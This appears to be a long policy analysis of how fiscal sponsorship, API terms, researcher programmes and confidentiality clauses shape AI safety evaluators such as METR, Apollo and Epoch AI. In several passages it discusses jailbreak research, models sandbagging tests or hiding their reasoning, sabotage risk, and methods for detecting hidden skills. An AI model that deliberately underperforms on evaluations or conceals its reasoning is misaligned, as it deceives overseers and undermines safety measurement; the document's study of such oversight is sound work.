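Apollo Research began under Rethink Priorities in 2023, and Rethink Priorities listed it among the projects it sponsored or incubated in 2024. Apollo's chief operating officer, Chris Akin, says the arrangement let Apollo launch much faster than it could have alone. His testimonial appears on the sponsor's own page, but the claim is plausible given the IRS's timetable. Apollo also received $339,000 through Manifund to hire three more researchers or engineers. Apollo had left Rethink Priorities' programme by the end of 2025.

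Apollo tested OpenAI's o1-preview before the model's release in September 2024. If Apollo was then legally part of Rethink Priorities, under something like Model A, Rethink Priorities would have been the party to the contract with OpenAI. This is an inference from how Model A works, since the contract does not appear to be public. Whatever the arrangement was, it did not prevent the testing.

METR started as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also had a theory group. ARC didn't offer fiscal sponsorship as a service, but the team's legal position resembled Model A. The team was still part of ARC when it tested GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023. In September ARC announced that the team would become a separate organisation, and it took the name METR in December. The two groups' work was different enough to justify separating them.

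METR is now a Delaware nonprofit with its own 501(c)(3) status. METR's *Privacy Notice* (2026) lists some of what it has to run for itself, including a system for job applications, two payment services for contractors and a representative in Europe for data protection law. METR also directs donors to a donor-advised fund that typically passes their gifts on every week. Someone at ARC or METR would have had to arrange most of this administrative work whether or not METR became independent.

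Apollo and METR could choose when to leave, but the projects of Effective Ventures had less choice. Its two charities, one American and one British, legally housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the donation pledge organisation Giving What We Can, the grantmaker EA Funds and other projects. These projects had no separate legal existence, so when FTX collapsed, its estate's claim fell on the charities. Money that one project had received could therefore put another at risk.

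In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that its projects would leave over the next year or two. Each project needed a legal entity with a board, charitable status, a bank account and a payroll, and those with staff in Britain and the US had to be able to employ people in both countries. Each also had to move its contracts, donations and intellectual property out of the old charity with the trustees' agreement. 80,000 Hours didn't complete its move until 2025. EA Funds merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism, so it didn't have to set all of this up alone.

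Sponsors also close for less dramatic reasons. Rethink Charity, a separate organisation from Rethink Priorities, decided in 2022 to wind down its sponsorship programme because it thought other sponsors could do the work as well at a similar cost. The Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity* had listed 13 projects, and any still there had to move elsewhere. *The Models* describes a structure that would limit some of these risks, in which the sponsor owns a separate company for each project. The company can receive deductible gifts in its own name, and the structure protects the sponsor from liability for what the project does, but the project still has to move if the sponsor closes.

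### Influence on research

For technical groups, sponsorship mainly affects administration and when they become independent. The published accounts of these sponsors and projects describe no case in which a sponsor refused or altered research, policy work or a contract with an AI company. This is weak evidence, because many of the accounts are sponsors' own pages and testimonials from satisfied clients, and a refusal would probably happen in a private call. Still, a sponsor earns a percentage of each project's money and loses that income when the project leaves, which gives it a reason that a funder doesn't have to let researchers get on with their work.

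Sponsors have more influence over which groups get started. By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects, or about one in 13. Some of the other 180 groups may have gone elsewhere or given up for their own reasons. Rethink Priorities said in its launch announcement that the programme advances projects it would like to see happen. This fits the law, under which a sponsor may only support work that serves its own purposes. Northeastern University School of Law (2025) advises projects to check that a sponsor's mission matches theirs, because sponsors differ in how closely they supervise decisions and restrict the use of funds. A group that one sponsor turns down can try another, and several sponsors now compete for AI safety projects.

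A fiscal sponsor is most likely to constrain a technical group when the group wants to sign a risky contract. If an AI company demanded heavy damages for a leak, a Model A sponsor would have to take on that liability, putting the money it holds for other projects at risk. Its board could reasonably refuse the terms even if the researchers would accept them.

The lobbying limit applies to the sponsor as a whole, so one policy group's lobbying reduces how much the sponsor's other projects can do. Ashgro tells applicants that it can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation, and its example of such work is a paper supporting a proposed AI safety law. That is a cautious reading of the lobbying rules, since publishing such a paper often doesn't count as lobbying. A policy researcher at a cautious sponsor might leave a bill out of her paper even though she could legally name it.

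## Terms of service and researcher access programmes

A safety group usually makes its first agreement with an AI company by clicking a button to accept the terms of service. The group can't negotiate these terms, but they are public, unlike most grant agreements. It is much harder to find out how often the companies enforce them.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its API and incorporate its *Usage Policy*, a list of what users may not do. The policy's current version is dated 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI has a services agreement for businesses and developers, in a version apparently from May 2025. In 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* had much the same bans on copying and competing, and a 2026 ConductAtlas summary still lists them.

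### What the terms forbid

| What a researcher might do | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak a model (get round its safeguards with special prompts) | Needs prior authorisation | Banned | Banned, with exceptions at Google's discretion |
| Work out a model's internal structure from its answers | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Train a small classifier on a model's answers | Needs prior authorisation | Allowed if kept private, or if it doesn't compete with OpenAI | Allowed if it doesn't compete with Google |
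| Train a rival chatbot on the answers | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The ban on jailbreaking is the term that matters most to safety groups, because a test of whether safeguards hold has to try to break them. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to bypass safety mitigations and makes no exception for research. Anthropic's policy exempts security research, but only on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. A group could therefore use Claude to attack its own server, but attacking Claude's safeguards is covered by a different section and requires Anthropic's authorisation. Google bans jailbreaking in a separate policy on prohibited uses, which allows the company to make exceptions for scientific work.

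OpenAI's definition of reverse engineering includes "model extraction or stealing attacks", and some published research fits that definition. In work from 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues inferred details of a model's architecture from log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each word. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one of the security risks of giving evaluators more access.

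Few nonprofits want to build a rival chatbot, so the ban on competing models probably affects few of them. Anthropic's Usage Policy is broader than its commercial terms and requires authorisation to train any AI model on Claude's outputs. Its examples, scraping and distillation (training one model to imitate another), suggest that Anthropic had competitors in mind. Read literally, the clause would also cover the four interpretability researchers if they asked Claude to mark which of 10,000 answers looked deliberately wrong and then trained their probes on those marks. They could ask for permission or use an open-weight model to do the marking, so the clause might delay them by a few days.

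Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's agreement gives the company the right to approve papers about released models, and both assign the outputs to the customer. OpenAI's agreement does forbid public statements about the customer's relationship with OpenAI without written permission. That shouldn't stop a group from reporting test results, since OpenAI welcomes research on its API in its publication policy, which is part of the agreement.

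The terms also affect groups that keep their test questions secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. Anthropic's terms bar it from training on what API customers submit, and OpenAI's allow training only if the customer agrees. According to ConductAtlas, Google may use material from Gemini's unpaid tier to improve its products, so a group with a secret benchmark is safer on the paid tier. A ChatGPT subscription can't replace an API account, because OpenAI's terms for individuals ban automated extraction of outputs.

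### The power to suspend an account

Anthropic can warn, throttle, suspend or terminate a user it suspects of breaking the Usage Policy. It can also end any customer's contract on 30 days' notice without needing a reason. Its customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. OpenAI can suspend a customer for any breach, sometimes without warning, but must make reasonable efforts to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem.

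A group that thinks the company has made a mistake has little recourse. Under Anthropic's terms, the two sides must spend up to 45 days trying to settle the matter informally before either can go to arbitration, which takes place in San Francisco for American customers. Anthropic owes nothing for losses caused by a suspension. The invented group spends $50,000 a month on salaries, so if all its experiments ran on Claude, a full 45-day wait for arbitration would cost it about $75,000 in salaries for idle staff.

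One person's experiment can also get the organisation's account suspended, which would stop everyone else's experiments. The organisation is responsible for all activity on its account, and Anthropic forbids customers to get round a ban by opening another account. Under a Model A fiscal sponsor, the customer is probably the sponsor, so a suspension might also affect the sponsor's other projects.

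A lawsuit is less likely than a suspension but could cost more. OpenAI's agreement normally excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, but not for customers who break its restrictions. It also caps total damages at what the customer paid over the previous year, except in cases of wilful misconduct. OpenAI could argue that deliberate jailbreaking counts as wilful misconduct. There appears to be no public case of an AI company suing a safety researcher on these grounds.

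### Suspensions that happened

Anthropic has enforced its ban on competing products at least once, against OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model* relays a Wired report that Anthropic cut OpenAI off in July 2025 because OpenAI's technical staff were using Claude. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI would still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Some people testing models have also lost accounts or received warnings. Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen, a film artist who was checking whether its image model reproduced scenes from films, according to an account he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in 2024. In September 2024 OpenAI warned users who had tried to get its o1 model to reveal its hidden reasoning. One was Marco Figueroa, who managed an AI bug bounty programme at Mozilla and said his warning followed a series of jailbreaks.

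No public account appears to describe a safety nonprofit losing API access because of its research. A group in that position would have good reason to complain publicly, as Southen and Figueroa did, so the lack of such accounts is some evidence that these suspensions are rare. It is weaker evidence that self-censorship is rare, because a researcher who reads the terms and drops a jailbreaking project leaves no public record and may not tell even colleagues.

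Researchers often publish jailbreaks, and companies seem mostly to tolerate this, so the bans are weaker in practice than on paper. This reverses the usual decoupling of rules from practice, because the company that wrote the rule is the one not applying it. The company can still choose to apply it at any time, so a group that has just published something embarrassing to the company can't be sure the tolerance will last.

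### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

The best-documented recent interference with research was a limit on a model's help, not a suspension. The 319-page system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, disclosed that Anthropic would make the model less effective on requests about building frontier language models, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's examples, which include pretraining pipelines (systems for the first and largest stage of a model's training) and AI chip design. Anthropic's reasons were that recent models could speed up their own development and that building competing models with Claude already broke its terms.

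Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. However, they would fall mainly on people who work on AI. If a group tested how well models can do AI research, Anthropic's filter might flag a large part of its test.

Suppose such a test has 200 tasks and Fable 5 at full strength would solve 140 of them, or 70%. Anthropic's filter flags 80 tasks, and the weakened model that answers them solves 40 instead of 56. The group records 124 successes, or 62%, and publishes this as the model's ability. No one could tell from the data that 80 of the answers came from a weakened model. The error is also the dangerous kind, because it understates the model's ability to do AI research.

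Anthropic reversed its decision late the next day, after critics, including safety researchers who usually defend the company, objected (The Next Web, 2026). *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that flagged requests would now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and that API users would receive a reason for any refusal. In the example, the group could now mark the 80 tasks as untested and report a score for the other 120.

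In a statement to developers, reprinted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses, while a hidden safeguard could be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. If that's right, researchers may now see more of their requests flagged than under the hidden system. I still expect most of them to prefer visible safeguards, because a known gap in their data damages a measurement less than an error they don't know about.

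Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics had feared the limits would stop academics from benchmarking the model. Anthropic changed course before anyone could document much harm. The newsletter also reports a false alarm from Fable 5's other safeguards, when the question "What is protein?" triggered a visible downgrade.

The underlying restriction remains. A filter works on the wording of a request, and a nonprofit studying whether AI could accelerate its own development will word many requests much as a competitor would. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that critics also suggested Anthropic might be trying to keep its models from helping competitors. Both motives could be real, and either would lead to the same filter.

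### The safe-harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that companies' terms and enforcement discouraged good-faith research, including red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or by offering a proper appeal. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

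Longpre and colleagues considered companies' own researcher access programmes a poor substitute, partly because the company chooses who takes part. But someone trying to get instructions for a weapon and someone testing whether a model will provide them may type the same words. If a company could never suspend a self-described researcher, many people would claim to be researchers to avoid suspension, which is why the proposal relies on outside vetting.

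Companies have adopted more of the paper's legal proposal than its technical one. After seeing a draft, OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to some academic work on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt.

Anthropic has moved towards granting permission case by case. Its policy mentions a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which approved users can get adjusted safeguards. Under the policy, hitting a block doesn't in itself mean a user has broken the rules. Neither programme is meant for research on how language models are built, the subject of the Fable 5 limits. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, so it has not adopted the independent vetting that Longpre and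 colleagues wanted.

### Credits for researchers

The large companies also give researchers free use of their APIs. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits, valid for a year. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives credits for work on AI safety and alignment. Google's academic programme is for people at universities and other academic research organisations, so an independent nonprofit may not qualify.

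These programmes appear to require no regular reports and to give the companies no right to approve papers. They provide the same models that paying customers get, under the same usage policies, so credits save a group money but don't allow experiments it couldn't otherwise have run. Taking free credits from a company may, however, make an evaluator look less independent.

The sums are small for a funded group. Suppose researchers ask a model 500 questions in ten wordings, 20 times each, for a total of 100,000 answers. If each answer runs to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) and a million tokens cost $15, the test costs $1,500, not counting the cost of processing the questions. A $1,000 credit would pay for two-thirds of it. The same credit could cover a graduate student's whole project, and OpenAI's programme mainly serves such researchers.

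### What each level of access makes possible

Charnock and colleagues divide outside evaluators' access to models into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels. Grey-box access, the middle level, gives an evaluator a limited view of the model's internals and some ability to retrain it.

| Level | Examples of what the evaluator gets | A question about sandbagging that it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
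| Black-box | Answers, and sometimes raw reasoning or a version without training to refuse harmful requests | Does the model score worse when the prompt hints that this is a test? |
| Grey-box | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning (further training) on the evaluator's own data, a view of some internal activity | Does a little extra training bring back a skill that the model seemed to lack? |
| White-box | All internal activity, the power to alter it, and training towards a goal the evaluator defines | Does suppressing the activity that a probe flags bring the skill back? |

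The public API gives less access than the black-box row describes. Charnock and colleagues class evaluators who can use only the commercial product as having no access before deployment. They warn that the product's safeguards can hide a model's capabilities, and that query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Ordinary customers do get some of the access in the second row, since some models return log-probabilities and OpenAI sells fine-tuning. However, Charnock and colleagues list unfiltered fine-tuning, whereas a company can screen the data that customers submit.

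Access to log-probabilities is one example of why the difference between levels matters. If a model agrees to a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it agree, because the chance of 30,000 refusals in a row is about 5%. At the prices above, testing a single request this way costs $450. If the model's agreement depended on its first word being "yes", an evaluator with log-probabilities could read the chance of that word from one query. This works less well when a model can agree in many different phrasings, as it usually can.

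The invented group's project spans two rows. Training a probe on internal activity needs only grey-box access, but to show that the activity causes the sandbagging, the researchers would need white-box access so they could change the activity and see whether the skill returns. No public API offers white-box access to a frontier model. A company could provide it without handing over the weights, through a special interface or on its own premises, but only under a negotiated contract.

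### When a company retires a model

An evaluator who tests a closed model can't keep a copy of it. Charnock and colleagues note that independent replication depends on stable access to the same model after newer versions replace it. Without that access, a critic who doubts a result can only read the original transcripts.

In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that many published papers relied on. After researchers objected, it kept Codex available through its Researcher Access Program. The programme usually offered access that researchers could also buy, but they could not buy access to Codex.

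OpenAI's current agreement requires it to tell customers if an update materially reduces what a service can do, and customers may then end their contracts. This helps businesses that can switch suppliers, but not researchers who need an older model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. This keeps replication possible in principle, provided Anthropic also agrees to run the old models for researchers who ask.

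A group can partly protect itself by publishing every prompt and answer and recording the exact model version and date. It can also run the same test on an open-weight model, so that others can check the method even after the closed model is no longer available.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

A group with enough hardware can inspect an open-weight model's internals, retrain it and keep it indefinitely. Some licences restrict its use, but the developer can't suspend an account or quietly weaken the group's copy, and the group doesn't need the developer's approval for jailbreaking experiments. An open-weight model is better than any public API for research on methods, such as whether a probe can detect a hidden skill.

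The usual objection to open models is that they lag behind closed ones, by about four months according to a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI. On that estimate, if a company releases a closed model in June, an open model should match it by about October. That is soon enough for most work on methods, but too late to inform the company's decision about whether to release the closed model.

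The gap is probably wider for a small group. The estimate describes the best open models, and the largest of these need expensive servers even to run. Training ten variants of one to hide a skill would cost far more. Four researchers with an ordinary grant would use smaller models, which may be a year or more behind, and would have to assume that their findings hold for larger ones. Companies also have unreleased models, which may be even further ahead.

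Even with more time, some questions can be answered only by testing a company's own system. Whether Fable 5 sandbags depends on how Anthropic trained it, and an equally capable open model from another developer may behave quite differently. An open model also can't show how well a company's filters work, or how the company responds when someone reports a flaw.

The two kinds of access work best together. The hypothetical group could use open models to find which prompts make a trained model hide its skill, and examine the model's internals to check that the hiding is real. It could then put the same prompts to a closed model through the API and see whether its scores follow the same pattern. A match would suggest, but not prove, that the closed model was holding back. The second step uses ordinary questions, so the group wouldn't need anyone's permission.

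## Confidentiality and publication clauses in contracts with AI companies

A group has to sign a contract with an AI company to test its unreleased models or read their raw reasoning. The contract usually includes a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep secret what the company reveals. It may also let the company read the group's report before it is published, and even block its publication.

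These contracts are unpublished, apart from a few excerpts that OpenAI posted in November 2025. One excerpt requires the evaluator to keep the contract's terms confidential, which may explain why evaluators describe their contracts instead of posting them. Most of the other evidence comes from METR and Epoch AI, which have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies.

### METR's first agreements

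In early 2023 the team that is now METR tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later wrote that it did all this work under NDA, and that it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the findings to influence the decision to release either model. OpenAI shared several versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and did not let the team fine-tune the model.

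METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a report on GPT-4 and Claude, dated 17 March 2023, among past work, so the companies presumably agreed to some disclosure. But if the team had found something alarming and the company had not wanted it disclosed, the team would have had to keep quiet or break its contract. METR says nobody should consider the work an audit.

### OpenAI's approval of METR's reports in 2025

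METR learned much more about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI answered METR's "assurance checklist" of questions that outside tests can't settle, such as whether training had taught the model to hide its reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. But METR could not publish its GPT-5 report until OpenAI's communications and legal teams had reviewed and approved it.

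Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR redacted from the GPT-5 report: details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. Outsiders can't check that claim without the missing text, although the items look like things a company would ordinarily want to protect.

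The redacted checklist matters most of the three, because METR relied on it. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, METR printed a table summarising OpenAI's assurances, none of which METR had independently verified. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed the abilities METR was measuring, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. The table gives no detail on the assumptions behind METR's forecast of future models, beyond the fact that OpenAI shared confidential information about them. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of that information, which itself depends on trusting OpenAI.

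### Anthropic's veto

METR has also reviewed risk assessments that Anthropic wrote about its own models. The first, in 2025, concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model might take on its own. According to METR (2025), Anthropic sent a small METR team the unredacted draft and asked for public comments on the argument and the planned redactions, without revealing confidential information. Because the two organisations had signed a mutual NDA, Anthropic then reviewed METR's text, made no changes and agreed to link to it.

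During that work, Anthropic gave METR permission to discuss an early version of the model with Apollo Research, which had also tested it. METR apparently needed this permission, so confidentiality terms may ordinarily prevent two evaluators of the same model from discussing it with each other.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, describes a stronger power, a veto for Anthropic over publication of the whole review. METR attributes the veto to the process still being a pilot. It reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how the new model's scale and training differed from its predecessor's. METR also commented on each of the five redactions in Anthropic's own report. It thought all five were reasonable, but pointed out that one passage marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

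The veto was still in place for METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, although METR agreed with the claim on other grounds. Anthropic allowed the review to be published without redactions. This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic did not use the veto to suppress ordinary criticism, but the veto has not been tested on a review that rejected Anthropic's conclusion. METR wants future publication reviews to cover only redactions.

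### The Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained its most independent terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote one public report covering all four.

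The companies had no right to approve the public report. As a courtesy, METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, and it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Neal & Leroy (2026), a law firm, announced that it had advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements. A group of four researchers might struggle to pay for such help and would probably sign the company's terms without negotiating.

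METR lists several reasons not to treat the exercise as robust accountability. Any company could leave unannounced until it approved the use of its non-public information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself and then withdraw. If a fifth company had done so, readers would still have seen a report on four companies. A company with poor safeguards would have the strongest reason to leave, and its departure would make the industry look safer than it was.

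Letting companies leave silently may still have been worthwhile. They had no earlier exercise of this kind to judge by, and some might have refused to take part if leaving meant public embarrassment. METR explains the option as part of keeping strong working relationships with the companies.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR marked a redaction only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. Without marking the gaps, it removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. METR does state in the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. With Anthropic's sabotage report, by contrast, readers could see where all five redactions were and read METR's opinion of them.

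METR also chose to hold back. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful author would cut many such claims about anyone, but METR lists these omissions among the effects of its relationships with the companies, so it apparently thinks it would otherwise have kept some of them.

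This is informal coercive pressure, and it remained after the approval right was removed. A reader commenting on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right for internal models, which METR can't test without the companies' consent. Because of this pressure, the report does little to help the public learn which of the four companies watches its agents least carefully.

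### An informal understanding and a legal right

METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, again needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams. The companies had given up approval only for the industry-wide report, and the new report covered one model, so OpenAI had not necessarily broken a commitment.

In a footnote to the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge conclusions about risk. METR says the review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone, and none that it considered problematic. The footnote adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, while METR could freely publish the parts that depended only on information that was public by then.

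The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) suggest how broad such a right can be. OpenAI calls them illustrative and doesn't identify who signed which contract, so METR's terms may differ. Under one excerpt, an evaluator can publish its work only if the use is non-commercial, the publication discloses no confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, and whatever the evaluator creates or discovers by using them.

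The same excerpt counts a model as unreleased if the public doesn't have it on the proposed publication date, so some of the confidentiality restrictions end when the model launches. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end two years after disclosure, except those covering trade secrets. But the public never gets some of the material evaluators most want to see. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version as well as the final model.

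Suppose an evaluator reads a model's raw reasoning and finds that it failed some tests on purpose. On launch day the evaluator could publish the scores, since any customer could then run the same tests. But it would need the company's approval to explain that the scores understated the model's abilities and how it knew. If the company refused, the evaluator could either publish misleading scores or publish nothing.

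The published excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and do not limit its reasons for refusing. A slow answer could do nearly as much damage as a refusal, because people pay most attention to an evaluation in the week of the launch.

OpenAI and METR also describe the review differently. On 19 November 2025, the date of METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, OpenAI wrote that it reviews and approves publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR's footnote lists only confidentiality and intellectual property. The difference could matter because a company might regard a claim that its model tried to deceive someone as a factual error. METR's informal understanding would rule out that use of the review but would be hard to enforce against the contract's wording.

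Outsiders would also find it harder to notice the use of some powers than others.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on OpenAI's models | Refuse approval | Possibly nothing |
| 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Veto the review | A missing review, if METR had announced it |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Withdraw before approving disclosures | A report on fewer companies |

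Anthropic's terms are the best in this comparison because they let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing a report. No public account describes a company blocking an evaluator's report, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since an NDA might stop the evaluator from saying so. Outsiders may not know which evaluators to ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors.

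### The case for letting companies review reports

OpenAI argues that confidentiality makes deeper access possible. It says it can show evaluators early models, raw reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards because they have promised not to pass on what they learn, and that reviewing reports before publication catches mistakes. It cites reports that evaluators published after its review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that no payment depends on the results. METR takes no money for these evaluations, though it accepts access and free tokens.

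METR largely agrees. It thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and "very reasonable" for them to check reports for accidental leaks. It also wants to try out evaluation methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. It therefore warns that the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust oversight or accountability.

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic supports the argument for confidential access. Anthropic at first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model under such pressure may learn to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could hardly have prompted that correction by testing the model through the public API.

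A company's need to protect its training methods justifies a right to redact a report better than a right to approve it, because the company can remove those details without blocking the rest. In some difficult cases the conclusion itself reveals confidential information, as METR's criticism about the scale of Opus 4.6's training apparently did. Even then, the company could remove the sentence and let the evaluator mark where text was removed.

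### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI concerned money. In 2024 OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the main terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. For the holdout, which Epoch was still finalising, OpenAI would receive only the questions.
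- Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose publicly that OpenAI was involved.

Unlike METR, Epoch was therefore free to publish results, but it could not say who was paying. It asked for permission to name OpenAI before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch apologised after some of them and other critics complained.

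Epoch gave two accounts of what its contract allowed it to tell these contributors. In the first apology, an online comment, an Epoch staff member wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and that OpenAI had access to much of the data. In its later statement, Epoch said the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

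Both accounts can be true if the contract kept OpenAI's name secret but allowed a general description. This would fit the first apology, according to which Epoch told some mathematicians that it had funding from an AI lab but didn't name the lab. If so, the clause limited what Epoch could say publicly, but Epoch was responsible for not giving every contributor the general description. It is unclear from the later statement whether Epoch could also have told them that the sponsor would own the problems and see the solutions. Critics objected to that access in particular, because a company can use a hard benchmark to improve its models as well as to measure them.

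The first apology also mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. As with METR's understanding about the purpose of OpenAI's reviews, the contract set out the company's rights, while an important protection for the nonprofit was informal. Epoch regretted not negotiating harder, but it had approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to pay, so it may have had little bargaining power. It has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

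Similarly, evaluators who bring their own tests to a company may have to keep its secrets without a full guarantee that it will protect their test questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. OpenAI says it offers "zero-data retention" (keeping no copy of what an evaluator submits) where needed. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max records that the versions with visible reasoning came without it.

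### How many days an evaluator gets

Short access can limit an evaluation as much as a publication clause can. No published contract specifies how many days access lasts, but companies and evaluators often report how long testing took. Many of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which the blogger miclchen compiled with help from an AI model and which quotes the source document for each figure.

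| Model | Released | Outside tester | Reported time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version | OpenAI's system card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | OpenAI's system card; METR's report |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
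| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days | OpenAI's system card |

These figures don't show a trend, because they cover different testers doing different work and leave out the many models for which nobody disclosed a duration. Most fall well short of the standard in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-5 came closest. METR got access on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before release, but its evaluation took three weeks. The most generous of the access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose would give evaluators more than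 20 business days.

The reported time can also overstate how long an evaluator has with the right model. METR received one version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed the second version as final on 11 November, but warned the next day that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review on 14 November. Most of the published results came from tests run after the warning, so the two-week evaluation depended mainly on its second week.

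If the report is to appear with the model, a required review leaves the evaluator even less time to write, because the company's lawyers need time to read the report before release. In this case the lawyers had five days, including a weekend.

At least one short testing period seems to have changed what an evaluator did. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release, and has indicated that it had less testing time than that. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Evaluators with only a week will probably favour tests they have already built, even when a new model needs new ones.

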